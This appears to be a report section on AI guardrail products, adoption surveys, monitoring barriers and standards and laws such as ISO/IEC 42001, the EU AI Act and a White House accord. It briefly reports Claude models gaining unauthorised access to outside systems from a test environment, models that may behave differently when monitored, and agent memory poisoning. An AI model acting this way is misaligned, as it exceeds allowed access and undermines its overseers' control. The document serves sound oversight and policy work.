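LionGuard has a large lead on Singlish, the local mixture based on English, but some of the same researchers built that test, and the scoring followed GovTech's own categories. LionGuard trailed Google and Meta on Tamil, so an agency with many Tamil speakers might want a second classifier. LionGuard also had the lowest score on this English collection, though it did better on three others. The figures for Amazon may be out of date, because AWS introduced a version supporting up to 60 languages only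 shortly before the paper appeared (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025).

LionGuard's classifier is only 3.2 megabytes and takes about a minute to retrain on an ordinary processor. An adapted Llama Guard 3 performed about as well overall but took 16 hours to train on a specialised chip. LionGuard's classifier can be so small because an OpenAI model first converts each text into numbers that represent its meaning, which accounts for most of the delay. The whole system handles roughly 250 to 300 tokens a second, so a 100-token question might take 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, which exceeds Galileo's target. Using OpenAI's model also means that text goes to OpenAI, and that an update to the model could force GovTech to retrain the classifier. GovTech has since released a "lite" version that uses a downloadable Google model instead, so an agency can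 run everything itself.

Sentinel spread gradually. In December 2024 it was in a closed trial, and GovTech considered it unsuitable for live systems. GovTech's *Sentinel* page, last updated in May 2025, called it a proof of concept. In August 2025, UNDP's *Responsible AI* reported that agencies were piloting it. By April 2026, GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, was describing a platform where agencies can use approved commercial models with Sentinel built in (Thian, *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*). Agencies that use the platform no longer have to remember to add a guardrail. Goh also described revised government security rules that match controls to a system's level of risk and give the system's owner more say over those controls.

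GovTech's published scores come from tests rather than live traffic, so they don't measure how often Sentinel wrongly blocks a citizen. Agents will also need more than Sentinel's text filters. In October, CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that the government was reviewing its frameworks to account for agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes a test kit that the government launched a week later to examine the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made.

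## How many organisations use guardrails and what holds others back

Singapore's public agencies can use a government platform with guardrails built in, but many other organisations have to find, pay for and run their own. Studies from 2026 give some idea of how many do, but none supports a sound estimate for organisations in general, because they covered different groups. In several, companies reported whether they were dealing with a risk, not whether they had any particular control running.

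### What the studies counted

IBM (2026) sponsored a study of organisations that had suffered data breaches, and Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* reports the study's AI results in detail. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and *State of AI trust in 2026*, from the consulting firm McKinsey, both draw on a survey of people who oversee AI risks or investments. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed a larger group for McKinsey in *The state of AI in 2026*. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on what companies publish about their agent products.

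| Sample | Who ran or paid for it | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 602 organisations with a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 | Ponemon Institute, sponsored by IBM | Apply access controls to AI models and data | 40% |
| The same 602 | The same | Use AI governance technology | 33% |
| About 500 organisations outside China, December 2025 to January 2026 | McKinsey and the AI Index | Actively mitigate unintended actions by AI systems | 29% |
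| The same 500 | The same | Have all necessary practices in place for controlling agents | About 30% |
| 30 agent products, as of December 2025 | University researchers | Document no guardrails | 9 of 30 |

IBM's figures come closest to measuring controls in operation, but they are still indirect. The access controls, which include multifactor authentication and role-based permissions, mostly determine who can use an AI system and don't check what it produces. "AI governance technology" is vaguer and could mean software that only keeps a list of the company's AI tools. In the same study, 46% of organisations said they secured the credentials that machines and agents use in AI work, which is closer to the least-privilege limits that agents need.

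IBM sells identity and security products, so it benefits from results that make such products look valuable. The sample was not random, so no margin of error applies. The researchers thought the sample leaned towards organisations with mature security programmes, but every organisation in it had also suffered a breach. The 40% figure could therefore be too high or too low for companies generally.

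In the study, 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. About 21% of the sample, or 126 organisations, had such a breach, so only about ten of those (8%) had proper controls. If the 40% figure uses the same definition, 241 organisations in the whole sample had proper controls, including 231 of the 476 (49%) without an AI-related breach. Some of the gap between 8% and 49% probably comes from hindsight, because an organisation that has just had a breach is likely to conclude that its controls weren't "proper". The gap is therefore weaker evidence that access controls work than it first appears.

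In the survey behind Stanford HAI's figures, about 44% of organisations considered unintended actions by AI systems a relevant risk, but only 29% were actively mitigating it. For inaccuracy, the figures were 74% and 71%. Controls on what agents do therefore seem to lag behind checks on whether answers are accurate. However, "actively mitigating" could mean using a filter, a written rule or a training course.

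Tinkoff and colleagues asked an even looser question. In May and June 2026, they surveyed 1,719 people at all levels about which risks their organisations were "working to mitigate", which includes projects that have not yet produced a control. They classed 6% of respondents as "high performers" because they reported significant value from AI and credited it with at least 5% of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. High performers were much more likely than others to be working to mitigate unauthorised or unintended actions. However, there were only 92 of them, and their organisations used agents far more widely, so they also had more to control.

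The figures on agent products measure what companies disclose. Staufer and colleagues found no documented guardrails for nine products, and they found public information on a sandbox or similar isolation for only nine of the 30. They looked for information on eight safety topics for each product, and 135 of the 240 entries were blank. They did not test the products, and only four of the companies sent substantive comments when invited to correct the entries, so some companies may have guardrails that they don't describe. The figures could also overstate use, because seven of the 13 products for businesses had documented guardrails that customers could set up, and some customers may never do so.

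### Why the figures disagree

Survey results differ even on written policies, which should be easier to count. In Stanford HAI's figures, 11% of organisations had no responsible AI policies, while in IBM's study 35% had no AI governance policies and another 33% were still developing them. This is probably partly because McKinsey, which ran the survey behind Stanford HAI's figures, surveyed people with responsibility for AI governance or expertise in it, and an organisation that employs such a person is more likely to have a policy.

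The same company could also count as using guardrails in one survey but not in another. Suppose a bank masks card numbers in its chatbot's replies but lets every employee use the underlying model. It would probably tell McKinsey that it mitigates privacy risks, and tell IBM that it has no access controls for AI.

The share of IBM's sample using AI governance technology fell from 39% to 33% in a year, but this doesn't show that any company stopped using it, because Ponemon studies a different set of organisations each time.

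A sound estimate would need a random sample that includes small businesses and questions about specific controls on specific systems, such as whether software checks a chatbot's replies before customers see them. Ideally, researchers would also inspect the settings at some of the companies, since a manager may not know that someone has switched a control off.

### NIST's workshops on monitoring

There is more evidence on what makes guardrails difficult to adopt, although much of it is opinion. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) collects the difficulties that practitioners and researchers see in monitoring AI after release.

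The report draws on 87 papers and three online workshops in April and May 2025. The participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One workshop had 33 federal attendees, another had 26 invited experts from universities, industry and civil society, and the third, for NIST's AI Consortium, had 157. These add up to 216, but the report also gives a total of over 250.

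The report covers monitoring and does not deal directly with filters or limits on agents, though many of the same difficulties apply to them. It also lists the barriers participants raised without measuring how common each one is. Staff took notes at the workshops and two reviewers sorted the remarks by theme, so a barrier could be included because one person mentioned it. At the largest workshop, about 84 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, with some choosing several roles. Ordinary businesses may therefore have had little influence on the list.

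Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What staff want to know | Difficulties that participants or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Gradual drift, and few reliable correct answers to compare with |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across different parts of the infrastructure |
| Human factors | Do people understand the system and get good results? | Little knowledge of who uses it and why, and users who ignore requests for feedback |
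| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Models that may behave differently when someone is monitoring them |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Changing policies, and little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | No settled measures of benefit, and open-weight models that are hard to follow after release |

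Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the papers, and security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected human factors. They also noticed that people discussing functionality mostly wanted better methods, while those discussing compliance were less sure what to monitor.

Other challenges affect every category. Rao and colleagues sort these into five groups:

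- trusted methods and tools
- visibility and transparency
- the pace of change
- organisational incentives and culture
- resources

The participants also left basic questions open, including who should monitor a system, how often, and how to combine automated checks with human ones. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The answer matters because checking every reply as it appears takes far more work than reviewing a weekly sample.

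### Barriers to AI itself

Surveys and interviews often mix obstacles to using AI at all with obstacles to adding guardrails to AI already in use. For example, 62% of organisations in Stanford HAI's figures named security and risk concerns as an obstacle to using agents fully, but the same concerns are also a reason to buy guardrails.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software engineering. In their everyday work, seven companies used nothing more advanced than AI assistants, four used agents for limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one had several agents working together. Four of the 12 had experimented with more advanced uses but had not adopted them in regular practice.

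The practitioners described four main barriers to using AI. Agents lacked information that the company kept in many places, and they performed poorly on the company's own programming languages and internal terms. The agents' output also varied unpredictably. Confidentiality rules often required data to stay on the premises, which limited the company to smaller and less capable models.

Automated tests caught some errors in generated code, but they couldn't establish that the code did what the developers intended. Companies therefore relied on people to approve the output, and one safety-regulated company required two reviewers. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues describe human review as the check companies trust, but also as a bottleneck, because reviewers find it harder to keep up as agents produce more. Here the lack of a good automated check limits the use of AI, so a better guardrail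 could increase adoption. But the sample was small, and the researchers recruited through professional networks, which favoured companies already interested in AI.

Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 AI experts and technology leaders for *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*. Most worked at environmental charities, and a few at humanitarian and development bodies. Ten described problems with their data, such as incompatible formats. Nine raised ethical concerns, including bias and AI's energy use, and nine described dependence on outside suppliers. Eight mentioned institutional inertia and seven a lack of skills. Most of these are barriers to adopting AI in general.

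A lack of skills can also keep organisations from adopting guardrails. Ali and colleagues found that this shortage usually left non-specialists to evaluate AI tools before purchase. Someone who can't evaluate a chatbot will probably also struggle to evaluate its guardrails.

### No trusted standard, and different needs

Companies choosing a guardrail have few independent evaluations to rely on. One workshop participant asked NIST whether commercial monitoring tools were available and added, "Has anyone assessed them?" Other participants didn't know what to measure, or what to do when a tool detected something unusual. Stanford HAI found that 36% of organisations named gaps in responsible AI tools and controls as an obstacle to using agents fully, and 28% named an immature supplier market.

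As a result, buyers depend on sellers' own figures, which can mislead, as AWS's advertised 99% did. Independent tests on unpublished examples would help most. According to one paper that Rao and colleagues reviewed, other fields may already have useful methods under different names. NIST was still considering how best to help organisations with monitoring when it released the report, and it invited comments.

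Even a well-tested product may not suit a particular use. The workshop participants said that each application had its own way of calculating results, which made it hard to build common monitoring features. For example, a bank might count wrong refunds, while a school might count answers that do pupils' homework for them.

The practical response is to share the guardrail infrastructure but keep the policies separate, as Singapore does with Sentinel. This reduces the work, but an organisation still has to write and test a policy for each use.

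### Cost, delay and scarce skills

Stanford HAI reports that 48% of organisations named limited resources or budgets as a main obstacle to responsible AI measures. These measures include policies and training as well as guardrails, so the figure doesn't show how many organisations found guardrails too expensive. Participants in the NIST workshops did mention the cost of comprehensive monitoring, especially when agents carry out long tasks or people need to review a system's work.

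Guardrails also take money from the same budget as the AI system. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, one in five respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and a guardrail that runs a second model adds to those costs. Staff time for reviewing blocked messages can cost even more, though cascades and sampling reduce both costs.

Procedures can cause longer delays than software. One workshop participant described waiting months for permission to run a field study that didn't need a full ethics review. A faster approval route for low-risk tests would let an organisation find out sooner whether its guardrails work.

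Organisations most often named a lack of knowledge and training as an obstacle, at 59%, up from 51% a year earlier. The figure may have risen partly because more organisations have started the work and discovered what they don't know. Rao and colleagues also found that employers had trouble hiring qualified people and training existing staff. One participant warned that having too few experts could lead to "blind spots and overconfidence".

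Charities face the same problem with less money. An interviewee in Ali and colleagues' study said their organisation struggled to attract qualified AI engineers, and the researchers note that such organisations can't match private-sector pay. Training can help, but a small organisation may do better with a service that specialists maintain for many users. The organisation would still need someone who understands its work well enough to write the policy and recognise a bad decision.

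### Blocked users and private data

A guardrail that blocks acceptable requests can lose support after an organisation installs it. For example, some businesses wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safeguards. A survey that records only whether a company has guardrails would miss this.

The survey behind Stanford HAI's figures didn't list false alarms as an obstacle, so it doesn't show how many organisations they discourage. Respondents put off by false alarms might have chosen "technical limitations" (38%) or "organisational resistance" (26%), but both options could also cover many other problems. A deployer can at least estimate how often its own guardrails raise false alarms by running a record-only trial, and can correct some of them through appeals.

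Monitoring also creates privacy problems. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to review a system's logs without intruding on users, and how to monitor a secure system that isn't connected to other networks. One paper in the review warned that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing logs. Even with names removed, the times and details of an agent's actions could help someone identify its user.

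Masking and local logs reduce these problems but do not remove them, so an organisation that handles medical records may reasonably accept weaker monitoring than a shop would.

### Gaps in responsibility

Developers and deployers can each assume the other is responsible for a guardrail. Staufer and colleagues found that consumer products tended to have built-in guardrails, while platforms for building agents, including those from Zapier and Salesforce, generally offered optional ones that customers have to choose and configure, often without much information about what the platform already does.

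The gap can arise on Breeze, HubSpot's platform for business agents. Actions by customer-created agents require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and customers can't inspect how the underlying model works. An agent's mistaken changes to sales records may go unchecked if the customer assumes HubSpot's model protection covers them while HubSpot leaves that risk to the customer.

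Information often fails to reach the people who need it. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors this and tells them. Workshop participants weren't sure where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. They also asked who should fix the problems that are reported.

Responsibility can be unclear inside a company too. Only 5% of organisations in Stanford HAI's figures had no business function in charge of AI governance, but just 19% of those in IBM's study reported coordinating their governance and security teams. According to McKinsey, organisations that put AI-specific governance roles or audit and ethics teams in charge averaged 2.6 out of 4 for the maturity of their responsible AI practices, compared with 1.8 for those with no clear owner. The difference doesn't prove that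 naming an owner improves the controls, since a company that takes AI risks seriously would probably both name an owner and have better controls.

A deployer could deal with much of this before launch by writing down, for each guardrail, who configures it, who tests it, who receives its alerts and who can stop the system. Suppliers would also need to describe their agents better, since only four of the 30 products had safety documentation for the agent itself as well as for the underlying model. If a supplier won't say which actions its guardrails check, the deployer should assume it has to check the agent's actions itself.

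### Competitive pressure

Participants in the NIST workshops said that companies had strong reasons to move quickly and few reasons to worry about harm to others. One participant said that suppliers wouldn't build monitoring features unless customers would pay for them. Companies also have little incentive to report incidents, because disclosure could embarrass them or expose them to legal claims.

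The problem is partly that the company paying for a guardrail may not be the one that benefits. Suppose a guardrail costs *c* a year and prevents expected harm of *H*, of which the company itself would bear a share *s*. Buying it reduces total losses if c < H, but saves the company money only if

c < s × H.

A guardrail that costs £50,000 and prevents £200,000 of harm is worth having, but a company that would bear only 15% of that harm, or £30,000, saves £20,000 by going without it, while other people lose £170,000. The company has a financial reason to buy the guardrail only if it would bear more than a quarter of the harm. Legal liability can raise this share, and so can customers who refuse to buy an unguarded product.

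Competition doesn't always discourage guardrails, however. Of the organisations that described the effects of their responsible AI policies, 19% reported getting products to market faster and 16% more slowly. A company that can control its agents may be able to use them for more valuable work, which would give it an advantage over its rivals. McKinsey also found that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were far more likely to see large financial benefits from AI. But McKinsey advises companies on such spending, and the companies that can afford it may have had other advantages.

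### Unapproved tools and changing products

Guardrails can't protect data that staff send through tools the guardrails don't cover. An employee who pastes a customer's file into a personal chatbot account bypasses the company's gateway, data masking and logs. In IBM's study, security incidents involving unapproved AI tools rose to 43%, from 20% in the previous year's sample. About half of these incidents led to lost or compromised data.

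Only 29% of the organisations regularly audited their use of AI to find unapproved tools. Emerging Europe recommends looking for AI subscriptions in network traffic, browser data, sign-in records and expense claims. Finding these tools solves only part of the problem, because staff usually have a reason for choosing them. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that people used ChatGPT every day without knowing how to use it efficiently, and the researchers found that high prices pushed some charities towards poorly governed consumer products. An approved tool therefore has to be good enough that people want to use it, and overly strict guardrails could send staff back to their personal accounts.

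The approved tools also keep changing. Workshop participants said they struggled to check new features before suppliers added them to products already in use. A meeting assistant that only wrote summaries last month might now be able to email them, and the organisation's tests of the old version would not have covered that risk.

Deployers can ask suppliers for notice of changes and keep new features switched off until someone has tested them. They may also need access to old versions. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues describe a company that had to be able to reproduce earlier results, so the continued availability of its models became a contract issue. Staying on an old version for too long is risky, since the supplier may have fixed safety problems in the new one.

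### Small firms

Larger organisations are adopting agents faster, so more of them are probably looking for ways to control those agents. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, the share of organisations using agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. The smaller group could include a manufacturer with thousands of employees, so readers can infer little from its figure about a firm with ten.

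Larger organisations also budget more for responsible AI. According to Stanford HAI, most organisations with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million on it, while 41% of those with at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more. A small firm may have nobody assigned to choose guardrails, let alone a separate team to test them.

Low awareness is a plausible barrier for such firms, but these studies offer little direct evidence of it. A survey of people who oversee AI risks misses companies where nobody does that job. The charities in Ali and colleagues' study were often short of skills and money, but the researchers interviewed senior specialists who already knew about the risks. More fundamentally, an owner who has never heard of guardrails can't name that as an obstacle to using them.

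If low awareness is common, the default settings in ordinary products matter a great deal. A small shop owner is unlikely to look for an optional guardrail but would benefit from one that was already switched on. Training and free tools could help owners who want to learn more.

### Organisations that may not need more guardrails

Some organisations have good reasons not to buy guardrails of their own. A florist who uses a chatbot to draft advertisements, enters no customer data and reads every draft before publishing it has little to gain from another filter. In the earlier formula, *H* is so small that even an inexpensive guardrail could cost more than the harm it prevents. Participants in the NIST workshops similarly asked when AI features in ordinary commercial software become too minor to need separate monitoring.

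Other organisations keep the risk low by limiting what they use AI for. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports that Infosys, which sells IT services, and the research firm HfS surveyed 500 large companies. Almost 60% said even their most advanced agents did simple, rule-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. One charity in Ali and colleagues' study avoided using AI for recruitment or for managing personal data.

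Such limits count as guardrails only if software enforces them. Surveys could miss some of these guardrails, because a company that never gave its agent access to payments might not think of this as a control.

An organisation can reasonably rely on its supplier's safeguards when they cover the harm in question. Another charity preferred Microsoft's Copilot because the charity's data stayed within its own SharePoint system. That may address concerns about where data goes, but someone still has to check whether Copilot has summarised a contract correctly.

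A low-risk use can also become riskier without the organisation making a new decision. Staufer and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's agent can answer a question or act on a website from the same chat window, so users may not expect a request to have real consequences. The florist should reassess the risk if the chatbot gains the ability to publish advertisements or spend money on them. Some companies may limit their agents to simple tasks because they lack the controls for anything more. In the Infosys and HfS survey, only 16% said their security systems could readily handle threats specific to agents.

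## Standards and laws that call for guardrails

A deployer that doesn't know which guardrails it needs can consult standards and laws, which set different kinds of requirements. Some require a management process, in which the organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls and checks them. Others require a specific technical control, such as an event log, and a few set a result that the system has to achieve. The bank with the refund assistant could satisfy a process rule by documenting how it decided to check refunds, and a control rule by installing a refund limit. To satisfy a rule about results, it would have to measure how many wrong refunds get through.

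| Instrument | Main demand | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management process | Voluntary, with optional certification |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Management process | Voluntary |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Management process with outside audit | Voluntary |
| NIST generative AI profile and OWASP lists | Named controls, as suggestions | Voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Named controls | Voluntary |
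| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Management process with a choice of controls | A voluntary way to meet legal duties |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Management process, named controls and declared accuracy | Law, applying from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU ban on "nudification" | A result: no such images | Law, applying since December 2026 |
| China's rules for generative AI services | Named controls and test scores | Law, with a supporting national standard |

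### Management processes

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An annex lists 38 controls, two of which bear directly on guardrails. The first requires the organisation to define and document what it needs to keep each AI system running, including at least performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. The second requires it to decide when to record event logs, and to record them at least while the system is in use.

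The organisation then writes a "statement of applicability" that justifies the controls it has adopted and those it has left out. The standard does not require an input filter or set a minimum detection rate. The bank could comply by using an excellent classifier or by having an employee read a sample of replies every week.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, recommends monitoring how a system behaves in production and giving named people the means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that departs from its intended use. That amounts to a stop control, although the organisation decides how it works and when to use it.

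President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
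2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

The wording about entering other systems followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed their own incidents.

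The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitment on board committees is less firm, as the companies "will aim" to have theirs meet by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

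No deadline applies to the auditors' findings, and the standards are internal, so a company could meet every deadline and still have weak controls. The Accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It would not directly affect the bank's refund tool, but the bank could benefit if its supplier's models became better controlled.

### What certification proves

An organisation can ask an outside certification body to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001. The auditors read documents, interview staff and check a sample of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. It is evidence that, when the auditors visited, the organisation had a working management process within the scope stated on the certificate. The audit has some value, since a bank preparing for it would have to decide who is responsible for each guardrail.

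The certificate does not show how often a guardrail makes mistakes. The bank could set a target of catching 60% of violations, record that its classifier catches 62%, and pass. It could also limit the certificate's scope to a tool its staff use and leave out the customer assistant. A buyer should therefore ask for the scope and the statement of applicability as well as the certificate.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who may carry out its audits, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, assess them within a narrow scope and then issue a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules on who can do them. But she is right that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

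Some certificates also involve testing the AI system. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA (the American accountants' association) and AIUC (a start-up that insures AI agents). It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes technical tests of agents, repeated every quarter. Retesting matters because a supplier may replace the model after a test, and the earlier result is weak evidence about the new model.

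Even a perfect test result leaves some uncertainty. If each attack succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for large *n*,

q ≈ 3/n.

If 300 test attacks all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attacks. These limits apply only to attacks like those tested, and a real attacker will look for something the testers left out.

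### Technical guidance that names controls

NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, adds more than 200 suggested actions to its general framework. They include monitoring generated content in real time and using content filters, based on rules or additional models, to prevent illegal, violent or otherwise harmful output. Organisations choose the actions that suit them, and the profile sets no minimum performance standard for filters.

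OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the risks to language-model applications and suggests defences for each. Prompt injection ranks first in the 2025 edition. The suggested defences against prompt injection include filtering inputs and outputs, restricting the application's privileges and requiring human approval for high-risk actions.

OWASP has a separate 2026 list for agents, which includes failures that spread from one agent to others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports two of the list's remedies, which are to cap the damage that one failure can cause and to check every sensitive tool call against a coded rule. A security team can use the OWASP lists to look for gaps, but they largely reflect practitioners' judgement, and an application with a defence for every entry can still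 be insecure.

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, published EN 304 223 in early 2026. It sets out 13 principles for securing AI, and its provisions separate requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). Organisations that run AI systems must log system and user actions, and should analyse the logs for attacks, drift and unexpected behaviour. They must also limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs. The standard is about security, so it mostly does not address false or hateful answers.

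NIST is still developing its guidance on agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on agent security. NIST is also preparing "overlays", which adapt its long-established catalogue of security controls to AI, including single agents and groups of agents.

Casper and Mindermann describe responses that show why simple rules for agents are hard to write. Anthropic and Perplexity warned about approval fatigue, and Microsoft wanted people to review only uncertain or higher-impact actions. OpenAI argued that an incident may result from "the specific order and combination of tool calls". A standard that required checking each call separately could miss such an incident.

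### Runtime assurance for agents

The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes in May 2026. It has no legal force. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles and divides the work on each among those who build, deploy and host agents.

Principle 7, runtime assurance, is that an agent should still satisfy the properties validated before its release, even as its memory, inputs and surroundings change. Suppose the bank's agent reads a false note that a certain shop never disputes refunds, and saves it to memory. The note could affect every later case involving that shop. The model, system prompt and guardrails would be unchanged, so repeating the original tests with an empty memory would not reveal the problem.

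The practical guidance splits the work as follows:

- Developers validate new information before the agent writes it to long-term memory, and build checkpoints so that staff can restore an earlier state.
- Deployers isolate sessions from each other, set the thresholds for intervening, and decide how long memories last and who can access them.
- Cloud platforms keep each session's memory and resources separate and clear them when the session ends.
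- Whichever of them monitors the agent does so independently, without relying on the agent's own reports.

At the bank, monitoring software could compare the share of refunds the agent approves for each shop with the share it approved during validation. If the share jumped for one shop, the software could pause the agent while staff restored its memory from the previous day.

Stopping an agent would not recover money already paid, so Principle 8, interruptibility, covers reversing an agent's actions as well as stopping it. The stop mechanism should run outside the agent, where the agent cannot tamper with it. The response can be gradual, from limiting the rate of tool calls to shutting the agent down completely.

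Some research supports the worry about memory. Casper and Mindermann cite work from Shanghai AI Lab in which agents that learned from experience became less safe because of particular things they remembered. But under Principle 7, each deployer decides which properties to check and how much drift to accept, so two deployers could both claim to follow it while running very different controls. Many of the examples are also companies' descriptions of their own products and frameworks, which do not show how well the controls work.

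Governments are taking a similar approach. Singapore's framework for AI agents calls for checks after deployment to confirm that a system "works as expected" and has not been affected by drift. It also recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and cases covered by limits that users set. China's TC260 standards committee is developing a specification that covers an agent's memory as well as its inputs and outputs.

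### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

Most of the EU AI Act's guardrail requirements apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. A bank's system for assessing creditworthiness is high-risk, but an assistant that handles disputed card payments probably isn't. In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit and recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as lifts.

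Four articles bear most directly on guardrails:

- **Logging (Article 12).** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Article 26, deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people overseeing the system must be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.
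- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The system must reach an appropriate level of each, and the instructions must state its accuracy. If it keeps learning in use, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs influence later ones.
- **Monitoring (Article 72).** The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use.

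The EU AI Act names some controls, such as logs and stop buttons. Article 15 comes closer to requiring a result, because it calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. But it doesn't set a number, so a company can't tell from the law alone whether its loan system is accurate enough.

Article 14 also depends on people using the power it gives them. Few of the paid testers in Anthropic's coding study refused a clearly dangerous command. The article requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but a warning about that tendency may not help much after many approval requests.

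Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to supply the missing detail on subjects including risk management, logging, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. Once the EU has formally accepted a standard, authorities will presume that a provider following it meets the legal duties it covers. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not create that presumption.

The European Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, and their late arrival was one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Leaving detail to standards makes the law easier to update, but companies may delay their own work until the standards appear.

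### General-purpose models

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

Developers that sign the chapter commit to safety measures that remain sufficiently robust under attack. The chapter's examples include monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and releasing it in stages. Filtering is one option among several, and developers have to show that their measures together keep the risk acceptable. They also commit to keep assessing that risk after release.

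Ansari objects that thresholds like the EU's depend entirely on training, although a model can become more capable afterwards if a deployer gives it more time to reason, runs it repeatedly or connects it to tools. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold, in one that makes many attempts.

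This criticism is fair to how the law selects models but applies less to the duties that follow, because a developer covered by the code has to consider filters, staged access and monitoring, which all concern a model in use. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. But a deployer that builds a powerful agent from a smaller model could fall outside these duties, and if the agent's purpose isn't high-risk, the Act would require few guardrails.

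### The EU's ban on nudification

The Digital Omnibus also banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026 and covers child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The provision, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits marketing, putting into service or using a system that produces realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

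The EU ban on AI nudification affects general image generators as well as apps made for that purpose. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design and abuse detection, before they can offer a system in the EU. The law thus sets the required result and lets providers choose their guardrails. What counts as adequate is still uncertain. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

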